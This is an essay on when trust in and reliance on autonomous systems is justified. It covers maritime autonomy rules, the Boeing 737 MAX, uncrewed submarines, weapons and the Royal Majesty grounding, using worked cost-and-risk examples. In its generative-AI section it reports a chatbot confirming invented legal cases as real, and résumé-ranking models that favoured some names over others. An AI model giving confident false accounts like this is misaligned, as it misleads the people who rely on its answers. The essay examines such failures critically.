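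Shore centres, which the Code calls remote operations centres, need a certificate for each autonomous ship they operate. According to DNV, each ship's flag state certifies the centre, so a centre running ships under three flags needs certification from three governments. Operators must be able to see which location controls a ship, and two locations must never control it at once. If a centre approved to run one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

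Every ship must also have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, even while the bridge is empty. The master may work ashore if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. These rules make it clear whom to hold responsible, but they don't ensure that the person can carry out their duties under the Code.

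IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) sets out the timetable for binding rules. The committee's December 2026 session was to set up a working group to plan an experience-building phase, in which governments try out the voluntary Code. Work on a mandatory version is due in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV adds that the committee recognised the timetable might slip, and that it can adopt the mandatory code without completing the experience-building phase. If it did, the binding rules might be based on less experience than people would assume from knowing there had been a trial phase.

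### Objections from the law of the sea

The Centre for International Law in Singapore published Friedman's (2026) critical assessment, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, soon after the Code was adopted. Friedman worked from an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public.

Friedman argues that the Code seems to contradict itself by defining autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention while also requiring human oversight. The contradiction is milder than it looks, because a function can run without intervention while someone remains able to intervene, as when a driving instructor sits beside a competent pupil with a foot near the brake. She also asks whether a remote centre could run without people. The final text largely settles this by defining a remote operator as "a qualified person" and requiring centres to have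 enough qualified staff.

Friedman's objections about international law are harder to answer. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial waters, but they can lose it by gathering information that threatens the country's security or by interfering with its communications. An autonomous ship covered in cameras might do either without anyone intending it. Friedman says the Code addresses risks to the ship's systems more than risks those systems create for others. This is only partly true of the final text, which requires fallback responses to avoid harming other ships and the marine environment. She seems right about information gathering, since the security chapter mentions illicit observation only as a danger to the ship and the people and property on board.

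She also notes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something humans do, and suggests that oil from an autonomous ship might not legally count as pollution. This seems unlikely, because the convention covers substances that people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and people send the ship to sea.

For a coastal state, a foreign ship's certificate is also testimony. According to Friedman, the draft resolution urged coastal states to admit autonomous ships if the states were convinced that the ships fully complied with the Code. The adopted resolution instead urges governments to facilitate safe operation and allows for additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions. A country that doubts a flag state's competence therefore has some freedom to ask for further evidence.

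### The ferry in Trondheim

Certificates mean little to many of the people who bear the risk. In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, Glomsrud and Bach (2023) propose a way to include these people. They define an ecosystem of trust as one in which trust exists among the people, technologies, institutions and environments that depend on one another. Like Song's network account, theirs includes the people around the machine, but they also ask what each group needs from the others.

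Glomsrud and Bach use the example of a small electric passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry isn't yet fully autonomous, but they discuss it as if it were. They group people by what each group could lose in an accident. Passengers, other people on the water and the remote operators are closest to the danger. Manufacturers and suppliers face liability, while investors, insurers and regulators risk money or reputation. Passengers therefore have the most to lose, and they probably have the least access to the evidence.

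Potential passengers also raised concerns that a collision test would not address. Some worried about crime on a ferry with no authority figure aboard. When the ferry stopped on the water for no clear reason during a trial, passengers felt uncertain and wanted to know what was happening.

Glomsrud and Bach (2025) say in *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* that people trust "correctly" when they base their trust on assurance, meaning grounds for justified confidence, and keep following rules and safety checks after they come to trust. They warn that an operator who thinks a ferry is infallible might skip those checks. This is good advice because the checks can catch a fault that appears later.

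Glomsrud and Bach illustrate correct trust with a story. Alice tells her old friend Bob that the ferry made her anxious, so he decides not to try it. Then a new colleague, Carol, explains its safety mechanisms in detail and shows him evidence. Bob takes the ferry, sees a safety certificate on board, hears a remote operator explain some waves, and arrives safely. They conclude that his confidence was justified.

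Bob has better grounds for trusting the ferry than he had at the start, but they are weaker than they seem. Carol helped develop the ferry, so she might have defended a worse one too. Alice has no such stake, but she knows little about ferry safety, and a safe ferry can feel alarming. Bob needed to hear from someone with Carol's knowledge and Alice's independence. His own trip adds little, because one safe crossing is weak evidence about rare accidents.

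Glomsrud and Bach call assurance "the only proven and available way" to foster and maintain correct trust. They work for DNV, which sells assurance, so the same question applies to their proposal. They may be right that passengers need assurance, but their ferry story doesn't show that nothing else works, and they say little about how a passenger could tell good assurance from bad.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

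Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly a chain of experienced organisations can fail. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from that one could set it off. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It could also act again after the pilots had corrected it.

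Boeing had evidence of the danger. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Certification guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing did not give the test result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

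The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. There are good reasons to delegate, since those employees know the aircraft and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to repeat their work. A US government advisory committee defended the delegation system in January 2020, after both crashes. But Boeing paid these employees, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it.

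A separate FAA group decided what pilots needed to learn. In 2016 it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing how much Boeing had extended the system. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

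Pilots therefore flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed. Many also lacked a working alert to tell them when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had found in 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the planes, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

Information was also lost further down the chain. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same plane with the same faulty sensor and regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail. Indonesian investigators found that this crew's fault report left out important details, including the use of those switches, and the next crew took off without that information.

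After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came about three months after the estimate.

Pilots seemed to have excellent reasons to trust the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had built 737s for half a century, the FAA had certified this model, and regulators around the world had accepted the FAA's decision. But much of that agreement was based on Boeing's own analysis, so the regulators' approvals added less independent evidence than they appeared to.

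European regulators carried out their own review of the redesigned plane rather than rely on the FAA's decision to clear it in 2020. Their pilots flew it before the regulators let it return to service in January 2021. A classification society could do something similar for the operator's ship by hiring its own wooden boat and choosing the night of the test.

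## Deciding when reliance is justified

Suppose the classification society hires its own wooden boat, and the operator's ship passes the test. The operator ashore then has better reason to trust the collision-avoidance system, but she still has to decide whether to leave the next encounter to it. People can be right or wrong to rely on a machine whether or not they trust it.

A captain's engine has failed in a gale, and her ship is drifting towards rocks. The only vessel near enough to help is an autonomous tug with a poor record, and she thinks it will probably lose the tow. She doesn't trust the tug, but she should still take its line, because without it her ship will almost certainly hit the rocks.

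Suppose the operator has excellent evidence that her system causes a collision in only one encounter in 10,000. Her trust that it will pass the next vessel safely is well-founded. But if that vessel is a cruise ship with 5,000 people on board, and Anders, the harbour pilot beside her, would fail only once in a million encounters, she should let him steer.

### A rule for the simplest case

Suppose an officer ashore could steer the ship past each vessel it meets, or the operator could leave the encounter to the system. Count each collision as a failure, and let

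- *p* be the probability that the system fails in an encounter,
- *h* be the probability that the officer fails,
- *c* be the cost of the officer's work per encounter, and
- *L* be the loss from a failure.

Over many encounters, failures by the system cost an average of *pL* each time. The officer costs *hL* for her failures plus *c* for her work. The system is therefore the cheaper choice if

*pL* < *hL* + *c*

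Dividing both sides by *L* gives

*p* < *h* + *c*/*L*

A company should rely on an autonomous system if the system's failure rate is below the human failure rate plus the ratio of the cost of the human work to the loss from a failure.

Suppose the officer fails in 1 encounter in 10,000, her work costs 200 dollars per encounter, and a collision costs 10 million dollars. These figures are invented, and real collisions are much rarer. Dividing 200 by 10 million gives 0.2 in 10,000, so the limit for the system is 1.2 failures in 10,000 encounters. At that rate, it would collide 20 per cent more often than the officer, and the saving on her work would equal the cost of the extra collisions.

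By the rule of three, the system needs about 25,000 encounters without a failure to show at 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below the limit. At 30 encounters per crossing and one crossing a day, that takes more than two years. The operator's ship has had 6,000 encounters without a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 5 in 10,000. If the ship had one collision, it would need about 39,500 encounters in total. The officer can stand by while the record builds, but any encounter in which she steps in should count as a failure unless someone can show that the ship would have passed safely without her.

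A company that wanted only the lowest average cost might not wait for 95 per cent confidence. If it initially considered every failure rate equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean encounters would be 1/(*n* + 2), which drops below the limit after about 8,300. Waiting for 25,000 also has drawbacks if the system is much safer than the officer, because the company pays for her work and has more collisions in the meantime. The stricter standard makes more sense when other people would suffer from a mistake.

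### Changing the stakes and the alternative

The limit depends on the loss and on who would otherwise do the job. The rates below are per 10,000 encounters, and the officer's work costs $200 per encounter in every case.

| Case | Human rate | Loss from a failure | Limit for the system | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's ship | 1 | $10 million | 1.2 | 25,000 |
| A failure costs far more | 1 | $1 billion | 1.002 | 29,900 |
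| A failure costs far less | 1 | $100,000 | 21 | 1,400 |
| The officer is tired | 3 | $10 million | 3.2 | 9,400 |
| The officer is excellent | 0.1 | $10 million | 0.3 | 100,000 |

Raising the loss from 10 million dollars to a billion hardly changes the limit. At a billion dollars, savings on wages justify almost no extra risk, but the rule never requires the system to be safer than the person it replaces. The limit depends much more on how good that person is. The operator's 6,000 encounters would be more than enough if a failure cost only 100,000 dollars, but far too few if the alternative were an excellent officer.

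The system must therefore be compared with whatever would really happen without it. Carmakers often use a similar standard, positive risk balance, which requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as one with a human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against taking the safety figure for human drivers from national statistics, and mentions comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers as an option. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that robotaxis could also attract passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. A robotaxi that was a little safer than a human driver would still increase the risk to someone who would otherwise take the bus.

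For the submarine MUM under the Arctic ice, there is no human rate to compare with, because nobody could do the job. The alternative is to stay in port and learn nothing. Let *V* be the value of the survey, and suppose the data go down with the submarine if it is lost. Ignoring running costs, the mission is worth attempting if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*, which gives

*p* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

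If the survey is worth 5 million dollars and the submarine 20 million, the highest acceptable chance of losing the submarine is 20 per cent. Fourteen similar dives without a loss would be enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below that limit. An operator can therefore be justified in sending MUM on a mission with a one-in-six chance of losing it, as long as the mission puts nobody in danger.

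British researchers faced such a decision with Autosub3, a seven-metre uncrewed submarine. Its predecessor, Autosub2, had disappeared beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) describes the process that the National Oceanography Centre then developed. The submarine's owner first decides what chance of loss is acceptable, on purely financial grounds that include the owner's appetite for risk. Experts then estimate the actual chance, and the mission goes ahead only if their estimate is lower.

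For a 2009 expedition to the Pine Island Glacier, the centre's director set the highest acceptable risk of losing the Autosub3 submarine at 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the ice and how much the scientists wanted to do. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports that the first risk estimates were far too high to meet these limits. Even the easiest plan had an estimated 26 to 56 per cent chance of loss. The team had no long record under ice, so it had asked outside experts how likely each fault from earlier voyages would have been to cause a loss there. For ice shelves, the experts' average answers ranged from 7 to 39 per cent per fault.

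The engineers redesigned a part that had failed. They also planned to monitor the submarine for at least the first 28 kilometres of each mission before sending it under the ice, because faults were most likely to appear early. These changes brought the estimates within the director's limits.

Autosub3's first three missions under the ice went well. On the fourth, it hit the ice 55 kilometres in and returned with difficulty to the meeting point. The missions had also revealed a ridge 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it. Experts put the combined risk of these at 9 per cent, the director approved them, and the submarine came back both times.

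The decision seems reasonable, since the chance of loss was below the limit and the discovery had made further missions more valuable. But the experts who assessed the collision worked for the centre, and the safe return is weak evidence for their figure, because Autosub3 would still have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving both missions if the true risk had been 40 per cent.

The submarine Ran made its last dive under the Dotson Ice Shelf, according to ITGC, an international research programme on the Thwaites Glacier. Ran's team had already obtained close-up images of the underside of the Thwaites Glacier, which nobody had explored from below. Here too, whether one more dive was worth the risk depended on what it could add, what Ran cost to replace and how likely the team should have thought it was that Ran would be lost, not on whether the submarine came back.

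### Risks to people who never agreed

The crew of another ship save nothing when the operator's company sends its officer home. At the limit of 1.2 in 10,000, they would face 20 per cent more collisions so that the company could break even. Including their deaths and injuries in *L* helps, but the rule would still let the company offset harm to them with its own savings.

An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose the officer would hit any kind of vessel once in 10,000 encounters, while the system would hit steel vessels 0.5 times in 10,000 and wooden boats 5 times in 10,000. If one vessel in twenty is a wooden boat, the system's overall rate is about 0.7 in 10,000. That is well below the limit and better than the officer's rate, but the fishermen in wooden boats face five times the risk they would with the officer.

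Koopman and Widen imagine a similar case on the roads, where automated cars halve the total number of deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, including but not limited to a cap on total risk. They also count harm that a vehicle causes without hitting anything. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some robotaxis had stopped because they couldn't handle a situation safely, which reduced their own risk of crashing but could delay a fire engine.

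*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the risk we impose on road users should depend on how vulnerable they are, whether they take the risk voluntarily, and whether they consent to it. The fishermen have a strong complaint on all three counts, because their boats are fragile, they have to work where the fish are, and nobody asked for their consent.

We can't require every fisherman's consent, though, or no ship could sail, with or without a crew. A more workable rule is that the system must not put any group at greater risk than a competent human officer would, unless that group agrees. Savings on wages then can't justify the added risk. For wooden boats, the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, and supporting a claim that the system meets it takes 30,000 encounters with wooden boats without a failure. Only one encounter in twenty is with a wooden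 boat, so the ship would need 600,000 encounters in all, or almost 55 years of daily crossings.

One ship can't supply that record. The company could pool the records of many ships or run far more night trials with wooden boats, though both methods have weaknesses. Until it has the evidence, it can keep an officer steering wherever fishing boats work and rely on the system elsewhere.

### What happens to the fleet and its crews

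The rule also treats every failure as a separate loss of the same size. Suppose a company has 100 ships and expects an average of one 10-million-dollar collision a year. If the collisions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is about one in nine million. But if they all come from a software fault that strikes the whole fleet once a century, the company will lose a billion dollars in one night. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the company might not survive the second, and rescue services couldn't reach 100 ships at once.

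Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco because, according to one explanation, a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile phone network. They ask what would happen after an earthquake, when streets full of stranded cars would do much more harm. A shipping company could reduce the risk of many ships failing at once by updating a few at a time, or by using different software on some of them, even if the second program were slightly worse on average.

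Relying on a system can also change *h*. Suppose the officers stop steering past other vessels, and after five years they fail 4 times in 10,000 instead of once. The limit for the system rises from 1.2 to 4.2 failures in 10,000. A system that fails 3 times in 10,000, which the company was right to reject at first, now passes without having improved. The company should therefore use the failure rate of a practised officer, and include the cost of keeping officers in practice in the cost of the system. If it lets their skills decline, it will also have nobody competent to take over when the software fails.

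### When nobody has to answer for a failure

A *responsibility gap* can open when a machine takes over a task from someone who would have been responsible for accidents. According to Schmitz and Braun, holding anyone responsible may then no longer seem justified. For example, the operator may have done nothing wrong, the engineers may have been unable to foresee the accident, and the system can't deserve blame.

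The gap can distort the company's decision as well as leave the victims without an answer. Suppose the company would have to pay the full 10 million dollars if its officer caused a collision, but only 1 million if the system did, because lawyers could argue that nobody was at fault. The officer still costs the company an average of 1,200 dollars per encounter, including her failures. The system costs an average of *p* times 1 million dollars, so the company's limit is now 12 in 10,000. The company would save money by switching to a system that collided almost twelve times as often as its officer, and other people would bear most of the cost of the collisions.

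A law or contract can remove this incentive by making the company pay for the system's collisions as it would for the officer's. A fisherman's widow would then get the same compensation whether the officer or the system was steering, though this doesn't settle who deserves blame.

Naming the responsible person in advance can create a different injustice. Koopman and Widen use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a machine's faults, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The master whom the MASS Code makes responsible for a ship with no one aboard could become one. If the alarm sounds only ten seconds before a collision, she should not be blamed for failing to prevent it.

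### An empty bridge in the open ocean

A company can rely on an autonomous system in some conditions and not in others. In June 2026, four companies agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for one of Polaris Shipping's ore carriers. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the crew would leave the bridge empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The project is a concept study, so it has not yet shown that an empty bridge is safe.

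Avikus, which makes autonomous navigation systems, will define what the system must do, and its parent company, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, will work out changes to the ship's design. Polaris will use data from its own voyages, including how quickly crews respond, to decide where the boundary between human and automated operation should be. ABS, an American classification society, will review the safety of the concept. Because ABS is also one of the four partners, a later check by someone outside the project would give more reason for trust than ABS's approval alone.

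The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the project as a test of whether the technology can save labour as well as improve safety. The rule shows why the open ocean is a good place to start. Suppose an officer's watch costs 50 dollars an hour. In a strait with ten encounters an hour, her work costs 5 dollars per encounter. In mid-ocean, with one encounter every 20 hours, her work costs 1,000 dollars per encounter. If she fails once in 10,000 encounters in both places and a collision costs 10 million dollars, the system's highest acceptable failure rate is barely above 1 in 10,000 encounters in the strait but 2 in 10,000 in mid-ocean.

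The system's record also grows slowly because the sea is so empty. Showing that it fails fewer than 2 times in 10,000 takes 15,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 20 hours, a single ship would need 34 years. The companies will have to depend on other evidence, and crew response times could be an important part of it. Two ships approaching each other at a combined 30 knots cover five nautical miles in ten minutes. If an officer needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, the alarm has to sound when the other ship is more than five miles away, and earlier still to leave time for a heavily loaded ore carrier to turn.

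How quickly people respond to an alarm matters only if the alarm goes off. Koopman and Widen argue that when no human is in charge, enforcing the system's operating limits has to be part of its safety, and that the hardest part is recognising when it has passed them. They describe a car that was trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing and so fails to recognise a construction worker directing traffic. A ship can measure fog or count the vessels on its radar fairly easily, but it would be much harder for it to detect a kind of hazard that its designers never included in the list of conditions.

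In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Manned and Unmanned Ships*, Searle proposes adjusting reliance in smaller steps by giving a ship a trustworthiness level from 0 to 4 that can change during a voyage. At level 4, the ship can make its own decisions. At level 2, it should do only a limited set of tasks with closer oversight, and at level 0, people should try to remove its autonomous control, though the attempt may fail. Poor maintenance can cap the level before departure, and missing data or a fault at sea can lower it. This approach would suit the ore carrier, as long as the ship has sensors to detect the conditions that should lower its level.

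### Weapons and the limits of a good record

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that a record of predictable behaviour is not enough for autonomous weapons. In a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish two kinds of trust. *Thin* trust means knowing what something will do in familiar situations, which is all soldiers need from a rifle. *Thick* trust, which soldiers need in one another, means knowing why someone acts, and this helps to predict what they will do in situations that training never covered.

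A soldier can't predict an autonomous weapon as she predicts a rifle, because it can choose its own targets and respond to changes around it. She also can't understand it as she understands a comrade, because it has no human beliefs or desires. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy leads to less trust. They suggest three remedies, which armies might have to combine: a specialist handler for each weapon, like the handler of a military dog; training the whole unit with the weapon; and a new way of developing and buying weapons so that everyone understands them.

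In terms of the rule, their argument is that nobody knows *p*. A commander can infer little about the next battle from the weapon's failure rate in past ones if conditions have changed, and an enemy has every reason to change them. Unlike the sea in the case of the operator's ship, an enemy can try to find the one situation that the system can't handle. Also, no amount of saved labour could compensate for killing civilians.

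*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that reliability always depends on the task, the user and the surroundings, so we should ask whether a particular unit can use a weapon reliably for a particular job. For example, missiles that home in on the strongest radio signal are highly predictable, but a commander who fires one where civilian transmitters are also operating is using it negligently. The article suggests that an autonomous weapon might need no human oversight while it clears an enemy trench, if strict limits on time and place confine it to that trench.

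This is the same approach as leaving a ship's bridge unattended only in mid-ocean, and it answers part of Roff and Danks's objection, since a narrow task leaves fewer surprises. But soldiers in the trench may try to surrender, and the laws of war then protect them. Confining the weapon to a mapped area doesn't help it recognise a surrender. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody can fully assure their reliability in operations, partly because of such unexpected situations. They also found that attempts to turn the laws of war and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed.

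A soldier can have thick trust in a weapon without treating it as a comrade. She needs something close to normative backing, meaning evidence that the weapon will still serve her aims, within the law, when its instructions don't cover the case. The joint training Roff and Danks describe could supply some of this evidence. A commander who lacks it should not delegate the decision to attack, even if the weapon has never hit the wrong target.

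### Relying on a single answer

A user of generative AI needs to know whether to rely on a particular answer, but a chatbot's error rate is an average over many questions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) sets out three conditions, beyond accuracy, that a system must meet for such reliance to be warranted.

*Epistemic humility* means that the system tells users about the limits of its competence in a way they can act on, and keeps doing so when they question it. *Epistemic access* means that users can inspect the evidence for an answer and challenge it. *Resistance to epistemic injustice* means that the system doesn't discount what people know because of who they are. Karnatak and colleagues hold that a system needs all three, and that excelling at one can't make up for falling short on another.

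They illustrate humility with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When others doubted that the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. The court penalised both lawyers. Karnatak and colleagues distinguish uninformed deference, in which someone accepts an answer because that is easiest, from misinformed deference, in which misleading signs of reliability persuade them to accept it. The lawyer tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, but it would probably have replied just as confidently whether or not they existed.

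Karnatak and colleagues cite tests of three legal research tools that gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. Some of these answers cited a real case that didn't support the claim, so a lawyer would have had to read the case to find the error. Suppose a tool's answer saves her 300 dollars of work, a false answer costs her firm 20,000 dollars, and she would make such a mistake herself once in 200 questions. Relying on the tool without checking is then worthwhile only if its error rate is below 2 per cent, which is her own 0.5 per cent plus the 1.5 per cent that the savings would cover. All three tools far exceed that limit.

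Now suppose the tool shows the exact passage behind each claim, so that she can catch 19 errors in 20 for 100 dollars' worth of work. Between about 1.0 and 2.4 per cent of the answers she uses will be false, depending on the tool. She saves at most 200 dollars on each answer, so the highest error rate she can accept falls to 1.5 per cent or slightly less. She could therefore rely on the best tool but not the worst. Humility in the tool could help in the same way, because she would know which answers to check.

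This suggests that humility and access are valuable mainly because they reduce errors or make them easier to find. If a tool gave one false answer in a million, a lawyer could reasonably rely on it without warnings or sources, just as Birgit's employer relies on her unease about the engine. Karnatak and colleagues allow the required level of each condition to vary with context. But if that level can fall to almost nothing for a very accurate tool, it is hard to see why humility and access are always necessary.

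The third condition is harder to replace with accuracy. Karnatak and colleagues cite an audit of three AI models that matched résumés to job descriptions. When researchers changed only the names, the models favoured names associated with white men over names associated with Black men in all 27 comparisons. A recruiter chooses whether to rely on such a ranking, but the candidates bear the consequences. She might fill every post with someone competent and be pleased with the system, even though it ranked equally good candidates too low for her to consider them.

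## Keeping an operator's trust in line with the evidence

An operator's trust in a system may stop being well-founded when the system, the conditions or her own habits change. In 1995, the officers of a cruise ship kept trusting their satellite navigation for more than 33 hours after it had lost the satellite signal.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. At sea, the autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current.

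About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose enough for the receiver to lose the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest.

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and two small codes on its screen. But the receiver stood in the chart room behind the main console, and nobody had connected the external alarm it could have set off. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check whether the receiver was marking its positions as invalid. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions, and the map on the console showed the ship on its track.

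The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's separate dead-reckoning estimate. But the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two estimates agreed however far the ship drifted.

The captain had his officers plot the ship's position on a chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. All the officers knew what the two codes meant, but none noticed them.

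The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position using signals from radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that the Loran-C and GPS positions were about a mile apart at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day. If the ship had drifted steadily, the difference at 5 pm should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two.

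That evening, the chief officer was looking out for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. An object appeared on his radar when and where he expected the buoy. Glare on the water kept him from seeing it, but he told the captain they had passed the buoy. The object was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away.

The second officer took over at 8 pm. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on the island of Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have failed to pick it up. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead. At 10:25 pm the ship ran onto a shoal, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody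 was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about 7 million dollars.

A depth alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes earlier, but someone had left it on its harbour setting of zero.

### When the officers' trust stopped tracking

The GPS receiver became untrustworthy at 12:52 on the first afternoon, when a cable came loose, but the officers' confidence in it stayed the same. Trust tracks a system's reliability only if it *would* fall when the system got worse, so the officers' trust must have stopped tracking this kind of fault before it happened.

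On earlier voyages, the GPS signal had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes, which made the map jump about and usually set off the position alarm. The officers seem to have concluded that the positions were good if the map was steady and the alarm was silent. A fault that made the map jump would still have lowered their trust, but one that left it steady would not, because they had begun to rely on the alarm instead of the receiver's own codes and the Loran-C. The NTSB uses the term *primary/backup inversion* for this habit of treating a backup warning as the main source of information.

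A few months before the accident, the company had moved the antenna to reduce the interruptions, which may have made the habit worse. The crew complained about interruptions much less afterwards, but they also had fewer reminders that the GPS could fail. The new position also left the cable where someone could trip over it.

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as a probable cause, along with poor training, the design of the system, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

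### Measuring trust and reliance

A shipping company that wants to know whether its operators trust a system too much can ask them. Researchers often use questionnaires in which people rate statements such as "I can depend on this system" from 1 to 7. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this *perceived* trust and distinguish it from the trust people show through their actions. They also distinguish reliance from *appropriate* reliance, which requires someone to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

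To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to count operators' responses to right and wrong output separately. Suppose two operators, Nora and Pia, each review 1,000 proposed manoeuvres, 980 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right manoeuvres accepted | Wrong manoeuvres accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 970 of 980 | 19 of 20 | 971 |
| Pia | 940 of 980 | 5 of 20 | 955 |

Nora makes more correct decisions, but she stops only one wrong manoeuvre, while Pia stops 15. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, gives a measure of how well each of them tells right from wrong:

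*d′* = *z*(share of right accepted) − *z*(share of wrong accepted)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong manoeuvres equally often scores 0, whether she accepts nearly all of them or hardly any. Nora scores about 0.7 and Pia about 2.4.

Even these counts don't show whether the system influenced anyone. If Nora would have turned to starboard anyway, her accepting a turn to starboard is little evidence that she relied on the system. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design like this. But it makes people think about every case before they see the advice, which an operator supervising an autonomous ship seldom does. The participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

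Questionnaires and behaviour can give different measures of an operator's trust, partly because a questionnaire usually covers the system in general, while the operator accepts or rejects a particular manoeuvre. She may distrust the system but accept its plan because she has no time to make a better one, so her acceptance rate may rise on a busy night even though her trust hasn't changed. She may also trust the system completely but check its plans because her employer requires her to.

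An operator who reports high trust in a system and accepts its wrong manoeuvres may need to learn where it fails. If she accepts them despite reporting low trust, a warning about overtrust won't help, because she probably lacks the time or the information to check them.

Neither measure alone would have revealed the problem on the *Royal Majesty*. Its officers would probably have rated the GPS highly an hour before the grounding, just as they would have a week earlier, when it deserved a high rating. Someone would have had to run the experiment Jacovi and colleagues proposed, making the GPS worse to see whether the rating changed.

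### Complacency and reactions to failure

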